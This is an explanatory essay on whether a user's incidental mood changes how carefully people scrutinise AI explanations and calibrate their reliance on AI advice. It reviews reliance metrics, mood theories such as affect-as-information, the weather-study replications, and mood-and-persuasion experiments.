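# Does a User's Mood Change How AI Explanations Are Processed, and Can Explanations Still Calibrate Trust?

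## What mood, explanation and calibrated trust mean

Many AI systems that give advice also explain it. Designers hope the explanations will help the person in charge tell good advice from bad, which is the main reason for having a person in charge. Social psychologists have long argued that mood changes how carefully people examine arguments. If both are right, an explanation might help a reader in one mood but not in another.

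Suppose two loan officers, Ines and Robert, review the same loan application from a bakery. The bank's AI system recommends refusal and lists the three factors that weighed most: falling revenue, a short trading history and existing debt. The recommendation is wrong. Revenue fell because the bakery closed for two months to rebuild its kitchen, and the accounts in the file show that it has since recovered. Ines is in high spirits because her football team won last night, while Robert slept badly and feels low. One of them opens the accounts, notices the closure and approves the loan. The other finds the three reasons sensible and refuses it. This case alone can't show whether mood affected their decisions, since one officer may simply be more careful than the other regardless of mood.

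### Moods and emotions

Affect means any feeling state. Its valence is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its arousal is how activated or calm the person is, regardless of valence. Contentment and elation are both pleasant, for example, but elation has higher arousal. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, describe mood as a mild, fairly stable state without a specific object, and emotions as more intense states that are about something. Robert's low spirits are a mood, whereas fear of losing his job over a bad loan would be an emotion. The distinction isn't sharp, because an emotion that fades can leave a mood behind.

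The same paper also separates affect by its source. In its example, a person is eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker shows them a photograph of a starving seven-year-old. The feeling the child's plight arouses is integral affect, because it comes from what the person is judging. The good mood from the sunshine is incidental affect, which has nothing to do with the child but may still sway the donation. Ines's mood from the football result is incidental. If the AI's curt refusal irritates her, or a fluent explanation reassures her, that feeling is integral.

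The distinction affects what counts as a fault. Irritation at a shoddy explanation carries some information about the explanation, and an officer who checks the file because of it may be reacting sensibly. A mood caused by a football result carries no such information, so experimenters mostly study incidental affect. They use a mood induction, such as showing a film clip or asking participants to recall a happy or sad event, before an unrelated task.

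### What counts as an explanation

The bakery list is a feature explanation because it names the factors that counted. An example-based explanation would show similar past applicants and what happened to their loans. A confidence score ("82% likely to default") is a borderline case because it shows how sure the system is but little about why, though researchers often study it alongside the others. A written rationale explains the decision in prose. Displayed reasoning shows intermediate steps or partial judgements made before the final output.

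None of these has to reflect how the system reached its answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues showed this in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), using deliberately bogus rationales. Participants guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw the predictions of a supposed AI. For one group, the researchers had ChatGPT write a justification around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. ChatGPT described one line as having "a sense of determination and perseverance in the face of adversity". Some justifications also praised the singer's delivery, although participants had learned that the AI used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. No participant remarked on the discrepancy.

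Noticing it would have taken scrutiny, which means making the effort to check whether an explanation supports its conclusion. The alternative is heuristic processing, where a person judges by simple cues, such as whether there is an explanation, how long it is and whether it sounds competent.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, which also depends on other factors. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may rely on it just to save effort, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

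People's reports of how much they trust or rely on an AI only partly match their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), stated reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed its recommendations, leaving about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. In the Eurovision study, the two measures pointed in opposite directions. The group with bogus rationales reported somewhat higher trust (a median of −0.22 against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2), but 7 of its 40 members ever switched to the AI's answer, against 10 of 40 without rationales. The differences weren't statistically significant, and only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, so this is weak evidence at most. But a mood experiment that only measures stated trust leaves open the more important question of whether mood changes how people act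 on the AI's advice.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the AI is. Overall calibration means a person's general level of trust fits the system's overall record. Case-by-case calibration is harder because trust has to rise and fall with the quality of each piece of advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, describes a common behavioural version of this standard, in which people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. The paper reports that explanations have rarely led people to do this.

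### Measuring reliance

Most of what matters is how often a person follows the AI's advice when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Discrimination is the rate of following right advice minus the rate of following wrong advice. If Ines follows 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, her discrimination is 50 percentage points.

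The table compares her with three other imaginary officers. Each handles 100 yes-or-no applications, the AI is right on 75 of them, and rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision.

| Officer | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Discrimination | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 75 |
| Accepts three in four at random | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 62.5 |
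| Ines | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 82.5 |
| Wary officer | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 67.5 |

The random officer matches her reliance to the system's overall record, yet does worse than a colleague who never opens a file. The wary officer discriminates as well as Ines, but he rejects so much good advice that he would do better by accepting everything. Neither discrimination nor accuracy is enough on its own.

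In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the rate for wrong advice went from 60.0% to 62.3%. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, was 9.9 points without explanations and 12.3 with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. Accuracy still rose by about three points, mainly because people accepted more advice from a system that was usually right, but at roughly 65% it remained below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of it.

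*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. The framework compares a person's score with the scores of two ideal decision-makers. Both choose case by case between the person's own answer and the AI's, but the second must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. The difference between the two ideal scores is the reliance loss, and the difference between the second ideal score and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss. For example, suppose the better of the human and the AI scores 75 alone, the first ideal decision-maker scores 85, the second scores 82, and the person working with the AI scores 77. Of the ten points that good teamwork could have added, the person gained two, lost three by following the AI too often or too seldom, and lost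 five by following it in the wrong cases.

The plain difference between follow rates has a weakness, which is that it mixes a person's eye for errors with their general willingness to say yes. Signal detection theory, a standard framework for yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, pulls these apart:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

Here H is the rate of correct yeses, F is the rate of mistaken ones, and Z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, and the criterion, c, is how much evidence the person demands before saying yes. Following right advice counts as a correct yes, and following wrong advice counts as a mistaken one. Someone who follows right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 50% of the time has a discrimination of 30 points. If they become more accepting but their sensitivity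 doesn't change, the rates might rise to 95% and 79%, and discrimination would fall to 16 points. So if a good mood only made people more agreeable, the simple measure would make it look like a loss of judgement.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received AI recommendations used a lower criterion than people working alone, meaning they required less evidence to say a theme was present. The difference was largest when the recommendations came with explanations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats human monitoring of AI systems, which some laws now require, as a signal detection task. In such monitoring, a change in the criterion matters even when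 accuracy stays the same.

Follow rates also count agreement that would have happened without the AI. If Robert would have refused the bakery unaided, his refusal isn't reliance. Many experiments therefore collect one answer before the advice and another after it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures based on these pairs of answers. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, out of those where the person starts wrong and the AI is right. Someone who switches to the right answer in 12 of 20 such cases scores 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their first answer, out of those where that answer is right and the AI is wrong. Someone who does so in 7 of 10 such cases scores 70%.

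Reporting only how often people adopt right advice, or only how often they resist wrong advice, would mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt right advice than feature explanations did, but less likely to resist wrong advice than no explanation did. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure depends on whether the advice was right. Asking people to answer both before and after seeing the AI's advice may also discourage switching. Spillner and colleagues found that people switched in only about 8% of disagreements, and suspect that committing to a first answer makes people cling to it.

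When the answer is a number, researchers usually compute the weight of advice. With A as the first estimate, R as the recommendation and B as the final estimate, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give it as

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{B - A}{R - A}$$

Robert expects the bakery to take in €200,000 next year, the AI forecasts €300,000, and he settles on €250,000. He moved €50,000 of the €100,000 between his estimate and the forecast, so his weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the forecast would give 0 and adopting it would give 1.

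That formula doesn't include the true figure. If the bakery goes on to take €300,000, Robert moved too little. If it takes €200,000, he should not have moved at all, but his weight of advice is 0.5 either way. The measure can't reveal overreliance unless the experimenter also varies the quality of the advice and computes the weight separately for good and bad advice. A mood that raised the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 would be a benefit with a good adviser and a harm with a bad one. Averages can also hide differences in how people use advice. As Love and colleagues explain, a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% averages 0.3, the same as someone who always moves 30% of the way. Only the first person could be choosing carefully when to follow the advice.

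### Three claims and two kinds of unreliability

The worry about Ines and Robert rests on three claims, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

1. **Mood changes scrutiny.** Testing this needs no AI. Experimenters can induce moods, hand out strong and weak arguments, and see who notices the difference.
2. **What an explanation does to reliance depends on scrutiny.** This could fail even if the first claim holds. The careful officer caught the error because the accounts were in the file; with nothing there to expose it, careful reading would have gained little. Mishra and colleagues suspect something similar in their own study, where the explanations described how the system reached its advice and added no evidence about the car.
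3. **The resulting variation, within and between users, is large enough to matter.** An effect can be real and still too small to change how anyone should organise human checks on AI. If mood shifts scrutiny a little, and scrutiny shifts reliance a little, the combined effect may be tiny.

A finding that mood changes reliance would not by itself establish the first two. Ines might mistake her good mood for a favourable reaction to the advice (psychologists call this affect-as-information) and accept it without reading any more or less carefully than usual. Things other than mood also affect scrutiny. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning, so an officer who already thinks bakeries are a bad risk may skip the accounts whatever her mood.

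The third claim is also ambiguous, because explanations can be "unreliable across users" in two senses. Suppose the bank finds that its two officers together follow half of all wrong recommendations. Robert may follow 70% of them every day and Ines 30%, or each may follow 30% on some days and 70% on others. Training Robert would help in the first case, but in the second the bank would have to identify the days when the officers overrely. Lasting traits produce the first pattern. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that people overrely more if they are low in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy and engage in effortful thinking. Passing moods produce the second pattern, though a person who is gloomy most of the time would contribute to both.

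Standard experiments compare a happy group with a sad group, which gives the average effect of the induced mood. They are poorly suited to measuring how far people differ from one another or how much one person's mood swings over a working month. Apparent differences between people can also be noise. In the used-car study, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, but with only 16 yes-or-no decisions each, chance alone would produce about 12. The statistical model therefore estimated almost no difference between participants, though some listings were much harder than others. Participants may still have used the advice differently, because someone who accepts more of it gains when it is right, loses when it is wrong, and can finish with the same score as a sceptic. Each participant also took part in only one session, typically about 17 minutes long, so the study can't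 show how the same person would have done on another day.

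## Theories of how mood affects judgement and careful thinking

Last night's football has no bearing on a bakery's accounts, so a theory of mood effects has to explain how Ines's good mood could affect her decision. Psychologists have proposed many mechanisms, some in which mood changes her verdict directly and others in which it changes how closely she reads. These theories often lead to different predictions about which of the two officers would miss the AI's mistake.

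### Feelings as evidence

The most influential account, affect-as-information, comes from the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. Around 1980 a leading view was that moods work through memory: a happy person recalls more happy things and so judges life to be better. Schwarz and Clore suspected that people treat the feeling itself as evidence. As Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, describes it, the process runs roughly like this:

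1. Someone has to judge a thing and implicitly asks, "How do I feel about this?"
2. They notice a feeling. People are better at noticing feelings than at tracing them, so by default they take the feeling to be about whatever has their attention.
3. The feeling then counts like any other piece of evidence. It counts for more when it seems relevant, or when the person is short of time, motivation or other information. It counts for less when they know the subject well.
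4. If they trace the feeling to an unrelated source, they discount it and turn to other information. If they have the feeling despite something that should have produced the opposite one, they give it extra weight.

Ines doesn't need to think "I feel good, therefore the AI is right" for this to happen. People use their feelings automatically, and only the fourth step takes some conscious thought. People can also overcorrect at that step. An interviewer who knows she is in a foul mood may blame the mood for all of her dislike of a candidate and rate him too kindly.

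Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, accept that a feeling attaches to whatever the person is attending to. Ines's good mood should count in favour of the AI's advice if she is looking at its three reasons, so she refuses the loan, but in favour of the bakery if she is picturing that instead, so she lends. We therefore can't use the theory to predict even the direction of the effect on reliance unless we know what the user is attending to.

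Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, first tested the idea on 61 undergraduates in a soundproofed room. The students thought they were in a study of memory for sounds. The experimenters told some of them that the room tended to make people depressed and tense, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing about its effects. During a waiting period, the students described a happy or sad event from their own lives in detail, then rated their satisfaction with life.

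Sad students who could blame the room were about as satisfied with life as students in whom the experimenters had induced no mood, and sadness had a larger effect on those who thought the room should have cheered them up. If mood worked through memory, the story about the room shouldn't have mattered, because everyone in the sad group had just been dwelling on something sad. The story made no such difference to happy students.

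### The weather study and its replications

In the second and much more famous experiment, Schwarz and Clore used the weather because they worried that the room was too artificial. They took phone numbers from the University of Illinois student directory and assigned them to sunny or rainy days. The sunny days were the first two of spring after a long grey spell, and the rainy ones came several days into a new stretch of low cloud. An interviewer, pretending to call from out of town, asked 84 people how satisfied they were with their lives and then about their current mood. She said nothing about the weather to some of them, first asked others in passing what it was like, and told the rest that the study was about weather and mood.

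People reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy days, but only if the interviewer hadn't mentioned the weather. Mentioning it raised reported satisfaction on rainy days and didn't change it on sunny days. This fits the fourth step above, since people who remember that it's raining can attribute their low mood to the weather instead of their lives.

The result was also implausibly large. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the difference at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, or about one standard deviation. That is slightly more than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who had married in the past year and people who had lost a spouse. With two kinds of weather and three versions of the call, each group had only about 14 people. With groups that small, a difference has to reach roughly three quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically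 significant, so a significant result could only reflect a huge effect or exaggerate a small one.

Larger studies found much smaller effects. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes two of them. In 2013, Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the weather with the reported life satisfaction of almost a million Americans and found no evidence of a systematic effect. Nor did the weather matter more on unseasonable days or days unlike the ones just before. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine replications of experiments on mood and life satisfaction, with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. Most of the effects were not significant, and they averaged about 0.15 standard deviations, whereas the original studies had typically reported between 1 and 2.5. An effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be about a quarter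 of a point on the scale used in the 1983 phone calls.

Lucas also doubts the early figures because they are larger than an indirect effect should be. A film clip or a sunny day can affect life satisfaction here only by changing mood, which must then change the answer, and some of the effect should be lost at each step. If sunshine lifts mood by half a standard deviation and each standard deviation of mood shifts satisfaction by 0.3, satisfaction rises by 0.15. Yet the published effects on satisfaction were at least as large as the usual effects of mood inductions on mood itself.

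Some evidence does suggest that weather affects life satisfaction. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, report "robust evidence" of a daily weather effect in Australia, while Simonsohn describes the effect in their data, some 90,000 observations, as basically zero. Both could be right, because even a trivial effect can be statistically robust in a sample that large. *How weather conditions affect well-being* cites a German study that also found higher satisfaction on sunny days, but still presents the 1983 result as established, without mentioning the failed replications.

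Defenders of the original work argue that the 1983 calls took place on carefully chosen days, and that the first sun of spring affects people more than the fiftieth sunny day of summer. Simonsohn points out that the original data don't fit this explanation, because the rainy-day group stood out, and those days resembled the days before them. Defenders also argue that survey respondents answer many questions before they reach life satisfaction, and so may already have attributed their mood to something else. But a student who was called in the afternoon might also have attributed their mood to something earlier in the day.

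Schwarz made a better objection in an email to Simonsohn. The 1983 study was about misattributing mood, and weather was just a way of producing one. The survey studies never measured mood. If weather barely affects how people feel, its failure to affect life satisfaction tells us little about what feelings do. That may well be the case, as Yarkoni (2015) notes in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather* that studies have mostly failed to detect any effect of weather on mood. But this also makes the 1983 result harder to believe, since that study relied on weather to change mood. The objection also has less force against Yap and colleagues, who set out to test mood.

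Schwarz and Fritz Strack make the general form of this argument, about the replication of a different study, in *Does Merely Going Through the Same Moves Make for a "Direct" Replication?* (2014). They argue that replicators have to recreate the psychological conditions and check that they've done so, not just repeat the procedure. The replicators agreed in principle, but added that a theory should specify in advance the conditions it needs, which seems right to me as a standard for mood research too.

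Simonsohn himself says that the failed replications don't show affect-as-information to be wrong, and Lucas thinks the process is probably real but weak. The theory's most distinctive claim, that naming the source of a feeling removes its influence, is now very hard to test on life satisfaction, because reliably showing that a remark removes an effect of 0.15 would take about 1,400 people in each of four groups, a hundred times as many as in 1983. But life satisfaction may be a poor test of the theory, which predicts that feelings matter less when other information is plentiful. People know a great deal about their own lives, whereas an officer judging an unfamiliar business has less information to use.

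Evidence from other kinds of judgement is mixed. Across three studies with 1,791 people, *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* found that people in naturally occurring good or bad moods judged events that matched their mood to be more likely. Because these moods were not experimentally assigned, a cheerful temperament could have produced both the good mood and the optimism. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, experimenters induced moods, and people's reports about their work, health and personality changed little or not at all. Job satisfaction was a possible exception, but with so many questions, some differences would be expected by chance.

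### Mood as a signal of how hard to think

In the effects described so far, people treat their mood as evidence about what they are judging, as when a user feels good and concludes that the AI is good. The second idea is that mood affects how hard people think, which researchers proposed after a prediction failed.

Schwarz and Clore had to explain why their stories about the room and the weather only affected people in bad moods. They first suggested that most people feel mildly good most of the time, so they look for an explanation when they feel bad. If so, sad people should be busy explaining their mood and have less attention left for anything else. Schwarz and three colleagues tested this by giving happy and sad people strong or weak arguments. Contrary to the prediction, the sad participants were the ones who engaged with the arguments.

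Schwarz (1990) therefore extended the theory in *Feelings as information*. People usually feel bad when something threatens them or goes wrong, and good when nothing does, so a bad mood can signal that the situation is problematic and a good mood that it is safe. It makes sense to distrust routine and look at the details in a problematic situation, while in a safe one people can rely on what they already know and perhaps try something playful. The signal sets only a default, which a person's goals or explicit instructions can override, and it loses its effect if the person attributes the mood to an unrelated source.

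This revision also gave Schwarz a new explanation of the original puzzle. Working out where a feeling came from takes analytic thought, which sad people do more of, so they are the ones who trace their mood to the room or the rain. The explanation is neat but, like the earlier one, it came after the data.

Both routes lead a happy Ines to accept the bad recommendation, but their predictions differ when the advice is right and the explanation is sound. If mood works as content, a gloomy Robert should reject more of this advice too. If mood works as a signal, he should read the explanation more carefully, find that it holds up, and follow the advice at least as often as Ines does. In signal detection terms, mood as content shifts the criterion, while mood as a signal changes sensitivity. Researchers can't distinguish the two routes with an experiment that uses only wrong advice.

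The remedies also differ. An officer who reads too little of the file needs a reason to read more, while one who has read everything but still lets a good mood decide a close case needs to realise where the mood came from.

### Capacity, mood management and stopping rules

In 1989 Diane Mackie and Leila Worth offered a simpler explanation of why happy people seem to process arguments less thoroughly. A good mood takes up working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, and leaves less for the argument. On this account Ines is distracted rather than complacent, and a few more minutes with the file should help her. Other researchers made similar proposals about low moods. *Affective Ingredients*, a review of the field by Gasper and Spencer (2018), says later work has cast substantial doubt on the idea. Good moods may leave capacity intact or even increase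 it, and a shortage of capacity alone can't explain why the same mood helps thinking in one setting and hinders it in another.

Duane Wegener and Richard Petty instead start from what people want. Happy people want to stay happy, so they avoid reading things that might spoil their mood. Sad people have less reason to avoid them. Happy people should therefore read pleasant material carefully, and Gasper and Spencer cite several experiments in which this happened. If the theory is right, Ines might, when happy, skim a grim list of reasons for refusing a loan but carefully read a cheerful list of reasons for granting one. Her mood would then make her worse at catching wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals.

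The related mood-as-resource model seems to predict the reverse, because it holds that a good mood makes bad news easier to bear, so people are more willing to hear it. Gasper and Spencer reconcile the two by proposing that mood's effect depends on whether the person needs the information. In experiments by Gasper and Zawadzki, happy people sought out more criticism when they needed help, and unhappy people sought out more when they didn't. If that carries over, a happy officer who knows that the AI makes serious mistakes might be willing to look for them.

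In Leonard Martin's mood-as-input theory, mood can make people stop a task sooner or keep going, depending on the question they are trying to answer. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues had happy and sad people list birds. When the question was whether they were satisfied with what they had done, happy people took their good mood as a sign that they were and stopped, while sad people carried on. When the question was whether they were enjoying the task, the pattern reversed.

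Checking an AI explanation has no natural end point either, so the same could happen there. In a good mood, an officer who asks "Have I checked enough?" would stop sooner, while one who treats finding errors as a game would keep going longer.

Martin also argued that a good feeling can count against the thing being judged. In one of his experiments, happy readers rated a sad story less favourably than sad readers did, presumably because a good sad story should have made them sad. Schwarz and Clore reply that the feeling still means "this is pleasant" and only the standard has changed, just as a sweet biscuit makes a poor salty snack. The dispute is partly about words, and by 2010 Schwarz's own theory gave a central role to the question a person is trying to answer.

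### When more thought means more bias

In most of these theories, careful thought protects people's judgement from their moods, but in Joseph Forgas's affect infusion model it can increase a mood's influence. In this model, moods bring matching ideas to mind, and the more a judgement requires people to interpret and fill in gaps, the more those ideas influence it. Forgas's *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust* reports three experiments, with 306 participants in total, on how people explain conflicts with their partners. People in bad moods blamed longer-lasting and more far-reaching causes. The bias was greater for serious conflicts, which they spent longer thinking about.

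This contradicts affect-as-information on when mood has the most influence. Schwarz cites evidence that moods have more influence under time pressure, when people can't consider where a feeling came from. Forgas expects the most influence on complex, unfamiliar judgements that people work through at length. Each could be right about different tasks. But if Forgas is right about tasks like loan decisions, Robert could study every page of the file and still be too pessimistic, because the gloomy reading of each ambiguous entry came to mind first.

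Forgas also accepts the signal route, and combines the two into a simple rule that happy people are more trusting and worse at detecting deception, while sad people are more sceptical and better at it. One of his experiments, with Rebekah East, supports only the claim about trust. People in good moods rated actors' facial expressions as more genuine, whether the expressions were positive, neutral or negative. This shows a general shift towards trust, but not that either group was better at telling real expressions from fake ones.

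In René Ziegler's account of expectancies, happy people expect good things, sad people expect bad things, and both look harder at whatever violates their expectations. In his experiments with Michael Diehl, happy people scrutinised a message more when its source was untrustworthy, and sad people did so when its source was trustworthy. A happy officer might therefore take particular care when reading the output of an AI known to be unreliable.

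### Anger, anxiety and certainty

Feelings differ in more than valence, or how pleasant they are. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant and can both follow a loss, but anger involves blaming someone for it. In a US survey soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues found that people prompted to focus on their fear gave higher estimates of risk than those prompted to focus on their anger. Theories that only distinguish good moods from bad can't account for this difference.

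Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton (2001) proposed that scrutiny depends on how certain people feel. Angry people feel sure about what has happened and who is to blame, and contented people feel sure that all is well, while worried and surprised people don't know what is going on. Certainty carries over to the next task and makes further checking seem unnecessary. Gasper and Spencer report that, in Tiedens and Linton's experiments, the quality of a message mattered less to people who felt certain than to people who felt uncertain. The effect of sadness depended on whether it came with certainty. If Tiedens and Linton are right, the usual contrast between happy and sad people may partly reflect a difference in certainty.

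Specific emotions may also affect unrelated judgements less than moods do, because people know what caused them. Robert knows that he is angry at his landlord, so he is less likely to mistake the feeling for a reaction to the AI. He may be more likely to make that mistake later, when the anger has faded into an irritable mood and he has stopped thinking about the landlord. Schwarz warns experimenters that simply labelling a feeling with specific emotion words can make people think about its cause and so remove its effect on their judgement. A detailed emotion questionnaire given just before the AI's advice might therefore remove the effect being studied.

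### Go and stop signals

Huntsinger, Isbell and Clore (2014) argue that a good mood is a "go" signal for whatever way of thinking is already active and a bad mood is a "stop" signal, so no mood has a thinking style of its own. In their account, happy people usually look careless because most people skim by default. If someone is already checking carefully, a good mood should encourage the checking and a bad mood should disrupt it.

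The evidence comes from experiments that first put people into either a broad, intuitive way of thinking or a detailed, systematic one. Happy people relied more on categories and rules of thumb after the intuitive preparation, which is the familiar pattern, but the pattern reversed after the systematic one. When neither style was active, mood made no difference, which could explain some of the null results in this literature. This dependence on thinking style also makes the theory harder to refute, unless experimenters establish which style was active before they see the results.

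Gasper and Spencer doubt that this overturns the older view, because a practised method of checking is itself a kind of prior knowledge. In Schwarz's theory, happy people rely on what they already know, which would include such a method. Under either reading, among bank officers with a firm habit of opening the accounts, the cheerful ones might be more careful.

### Arousal

Another group of theories concerns arousal, or how activated people are. In the classic version, performance is best at a middle level of arousal, because attention drifts when arousal is too low and narrows or breaks down when it is too high. The idea goes back to Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who in 1908 used electric shocks to train mice to tell two boxes apart. The mice learned fastest with medium-strength shocks when the boxes were hard to distinguish, but stronger shocks worked better when the task was easy. Psychologists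 later extended this pattern from shocks to arousal in general, which is a large extrapolation. The theory is also too flexible, because without an independent measure of where the middle lies, it can fit almost any result.

Intensity might also matter because it changes how much a mood influences people. In a 2009 meta-analysis of mood and creativity, Davis found stronger effects for moderately intense moods than for mild or very intense ones. Affect-as-information can explain this, since people overlook a faint feeling and can easily tell where an overwhelming one came from. But even if moderately intense moods have the most influence, people don't necessarily think best in them.

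Gable and Harmon-Jones add that the urge to act narrows attention, whether or not the feeling is pleasant. Amusement leaves attention broad, while desire and fear both focus it on a goal. Friedman and Förster think that activation explains the same findings better. In either case, narrow attention could help or hinder someone reading an explanation. It might help an anxious officer notice that two of the AI's reasons don't fit together, but it might also keep her from looking up the accounts elsewhere in the file.

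### What each theory predicts for a flawed explanation

These predictions are for a case where the AI's advice is wrong and the file contains enough to expose the error. The reader is focused on the advice, not the applicant, and their feeling has an unrelated source they haven't identified. Most of the theories were built for happiness and sadness, so many of the predictions for anger and anxiety are extrapolated from the theories' mechanisms.

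| Theory | Happy reader | Sad reader | Angry reader | Anxious reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood as content | Accepts the advice | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Mood as a signal | Misses the flaw | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Limited capacity | Misses it | Misses it if sad thoughts intrude | Misses it if angry thoughts intrude | Misses it if worries intrude |
| Managing one's mood | Misses it if the explanation is unpleasant to read, catches it if pleasant | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
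| Mood-as-input | Misses it if asking "Have I checked enough?", catches it if asking "Am I enjoying this?" | The reverse | The reverse | The reverse |
| Affect infusion | Trusts the advice and misses the flaw | Doubts the advice and catches the flaw | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Expectancies | Misses it if the AI has a good reputation, catches it if bad | The reverse | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
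| Certainty | Misses it | Catches it if unsure, misses it if sure | Misses it | Catches it |
| Go or stop signal | Catches it if already in a checking frame of mind, misses it if skimming | The reverse | The reverse, if anger acts as a stop signal | The reverse |
| Arousal | Catches it if moderately alert, misses it if elated | Misses it if listless | Misses it if very angry | Catches it if mildly anxious, misses it if very anxious |

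The popular summary of this literature, that happy people are careless and sad people careful, matches only three of the ten rows without further conditions. It is still the easiest version to borrow, and writing on AI has begun to use ideas from mood research without testing them. For example, Eigner and Händler's (2024) literature review, *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, lists emotions among the psychological factors that shape how people use advice from large language models. They gathered factors from research on AI and on decision-making in general, then derived assumptions about how these would work with language models, without running an experiment on mood.

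Studying angry readers would separate the theories better than the usual comparison of happy and sad ones. If any unpleasant feeling signals a problem, an angry reader should read faulty AI advice closely and catch the error. If feeling certain makes people read less carefully, an angry reader should miss the error, because anger tends to come with certainty. If mood directly shapes what people conclude, an angry reader should reject the advice without finding the error. That would look like good judgement when the AI is wrong, but the same reader would also reject correct advice.

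Giving people more time would also help distinguish these theories. If the limited-capacity account is right, more time should help happy readers catch up. If affect-as-information is right, it should weaken the influence of mood on everyone, because people can work out why they feel as they do. If affect infusion is right, more time could widen the difference between happy and sad readers, at least in ambiguous cases that need a lot of interpretation.

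## Experiments on mood and the weighing of arguments

Most of the evidence on whether mood changes scrutiny comes from persuasion experiments that did not involve AI. Researchers put people in a good or bad mood, give them strong or weak arguments for the same proposal, and ask how much they agree with it. People who think about the arguments should agree more after hearing strong ones. If sad people do, but happy people agree about equally whether the arguments are strong or weak, the happy people probably thought less about the arguments.

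Using both versions separates two ways in which mood could matter, as Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1990), in *Mood and persuasion*, explain. People who take a good mood as evidence for a proposal should like it more however good the arguments are, so agreement would rise for both versions and the gap between them would stay the same. A change in scrutiny should change the gap. The number to look at is therefore a difference between two gaps:

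$$(\text{strong} - \text{weak})_{\text{sad}} - (\text{strong} - \text{weak})_{\text{happy}}$$

Each term is a group's average agreement. A positive result means argument quality mattered more to sad people than to happy ones.

Experiments on how mood affects the weighing of arguments are the closest parallel in mood research to reading an AI explanation. Strong arguments correspond to sound explanations and weak arguments to flawed ones. The difference in agreement between strong and weak arguments corresponds to discrimination in studies of reliance.

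These experiments only loosely resemble decisions made with an AI's advice. Participants usually hear a single message once and never learn whether it was right. They aren't given an accuracy rate for the speaker, such as 75%. They report an attitude instead of making a decision, and often the question, such as whether student fees should go up, has no correct answer. The weak arguments are also obviously weak, whereas the AI's three reasons for refusing the bakery sound good until someone checks the accounts. An officer could therefore be very sensitive to bad arguments and still miss the mistake.

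### Happy students and weak arguments

In the best-known version, Herbert Bless and three colleagues asked 87 female students at a German university to spend 15 minutes describing a pleasant or unpleasant event from their lives. The students then listened to a tape arguing for higher student services fees. The researchers told some of them that the study was about language comprehension, so these students had no particular reason to judge the arguments.

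On a nine-point scale, sad students in this condition gave the proposal 5.4 after strong arguments and 3.0 after weak ones, while happy students gave it 4.6 and 4.7. The effect of argument strength was therefore 2.5 points larger among sad students. Students who had heard no message gave the proposal 3.3, so weak arguments persuaded the happy students about as well as strong ones. The thoughts students listed afterwards followed the same pattern. Among sad students, 31% were favourable after strong arguments and 6% after weak ones, compared with 14% and 16% among happy students.

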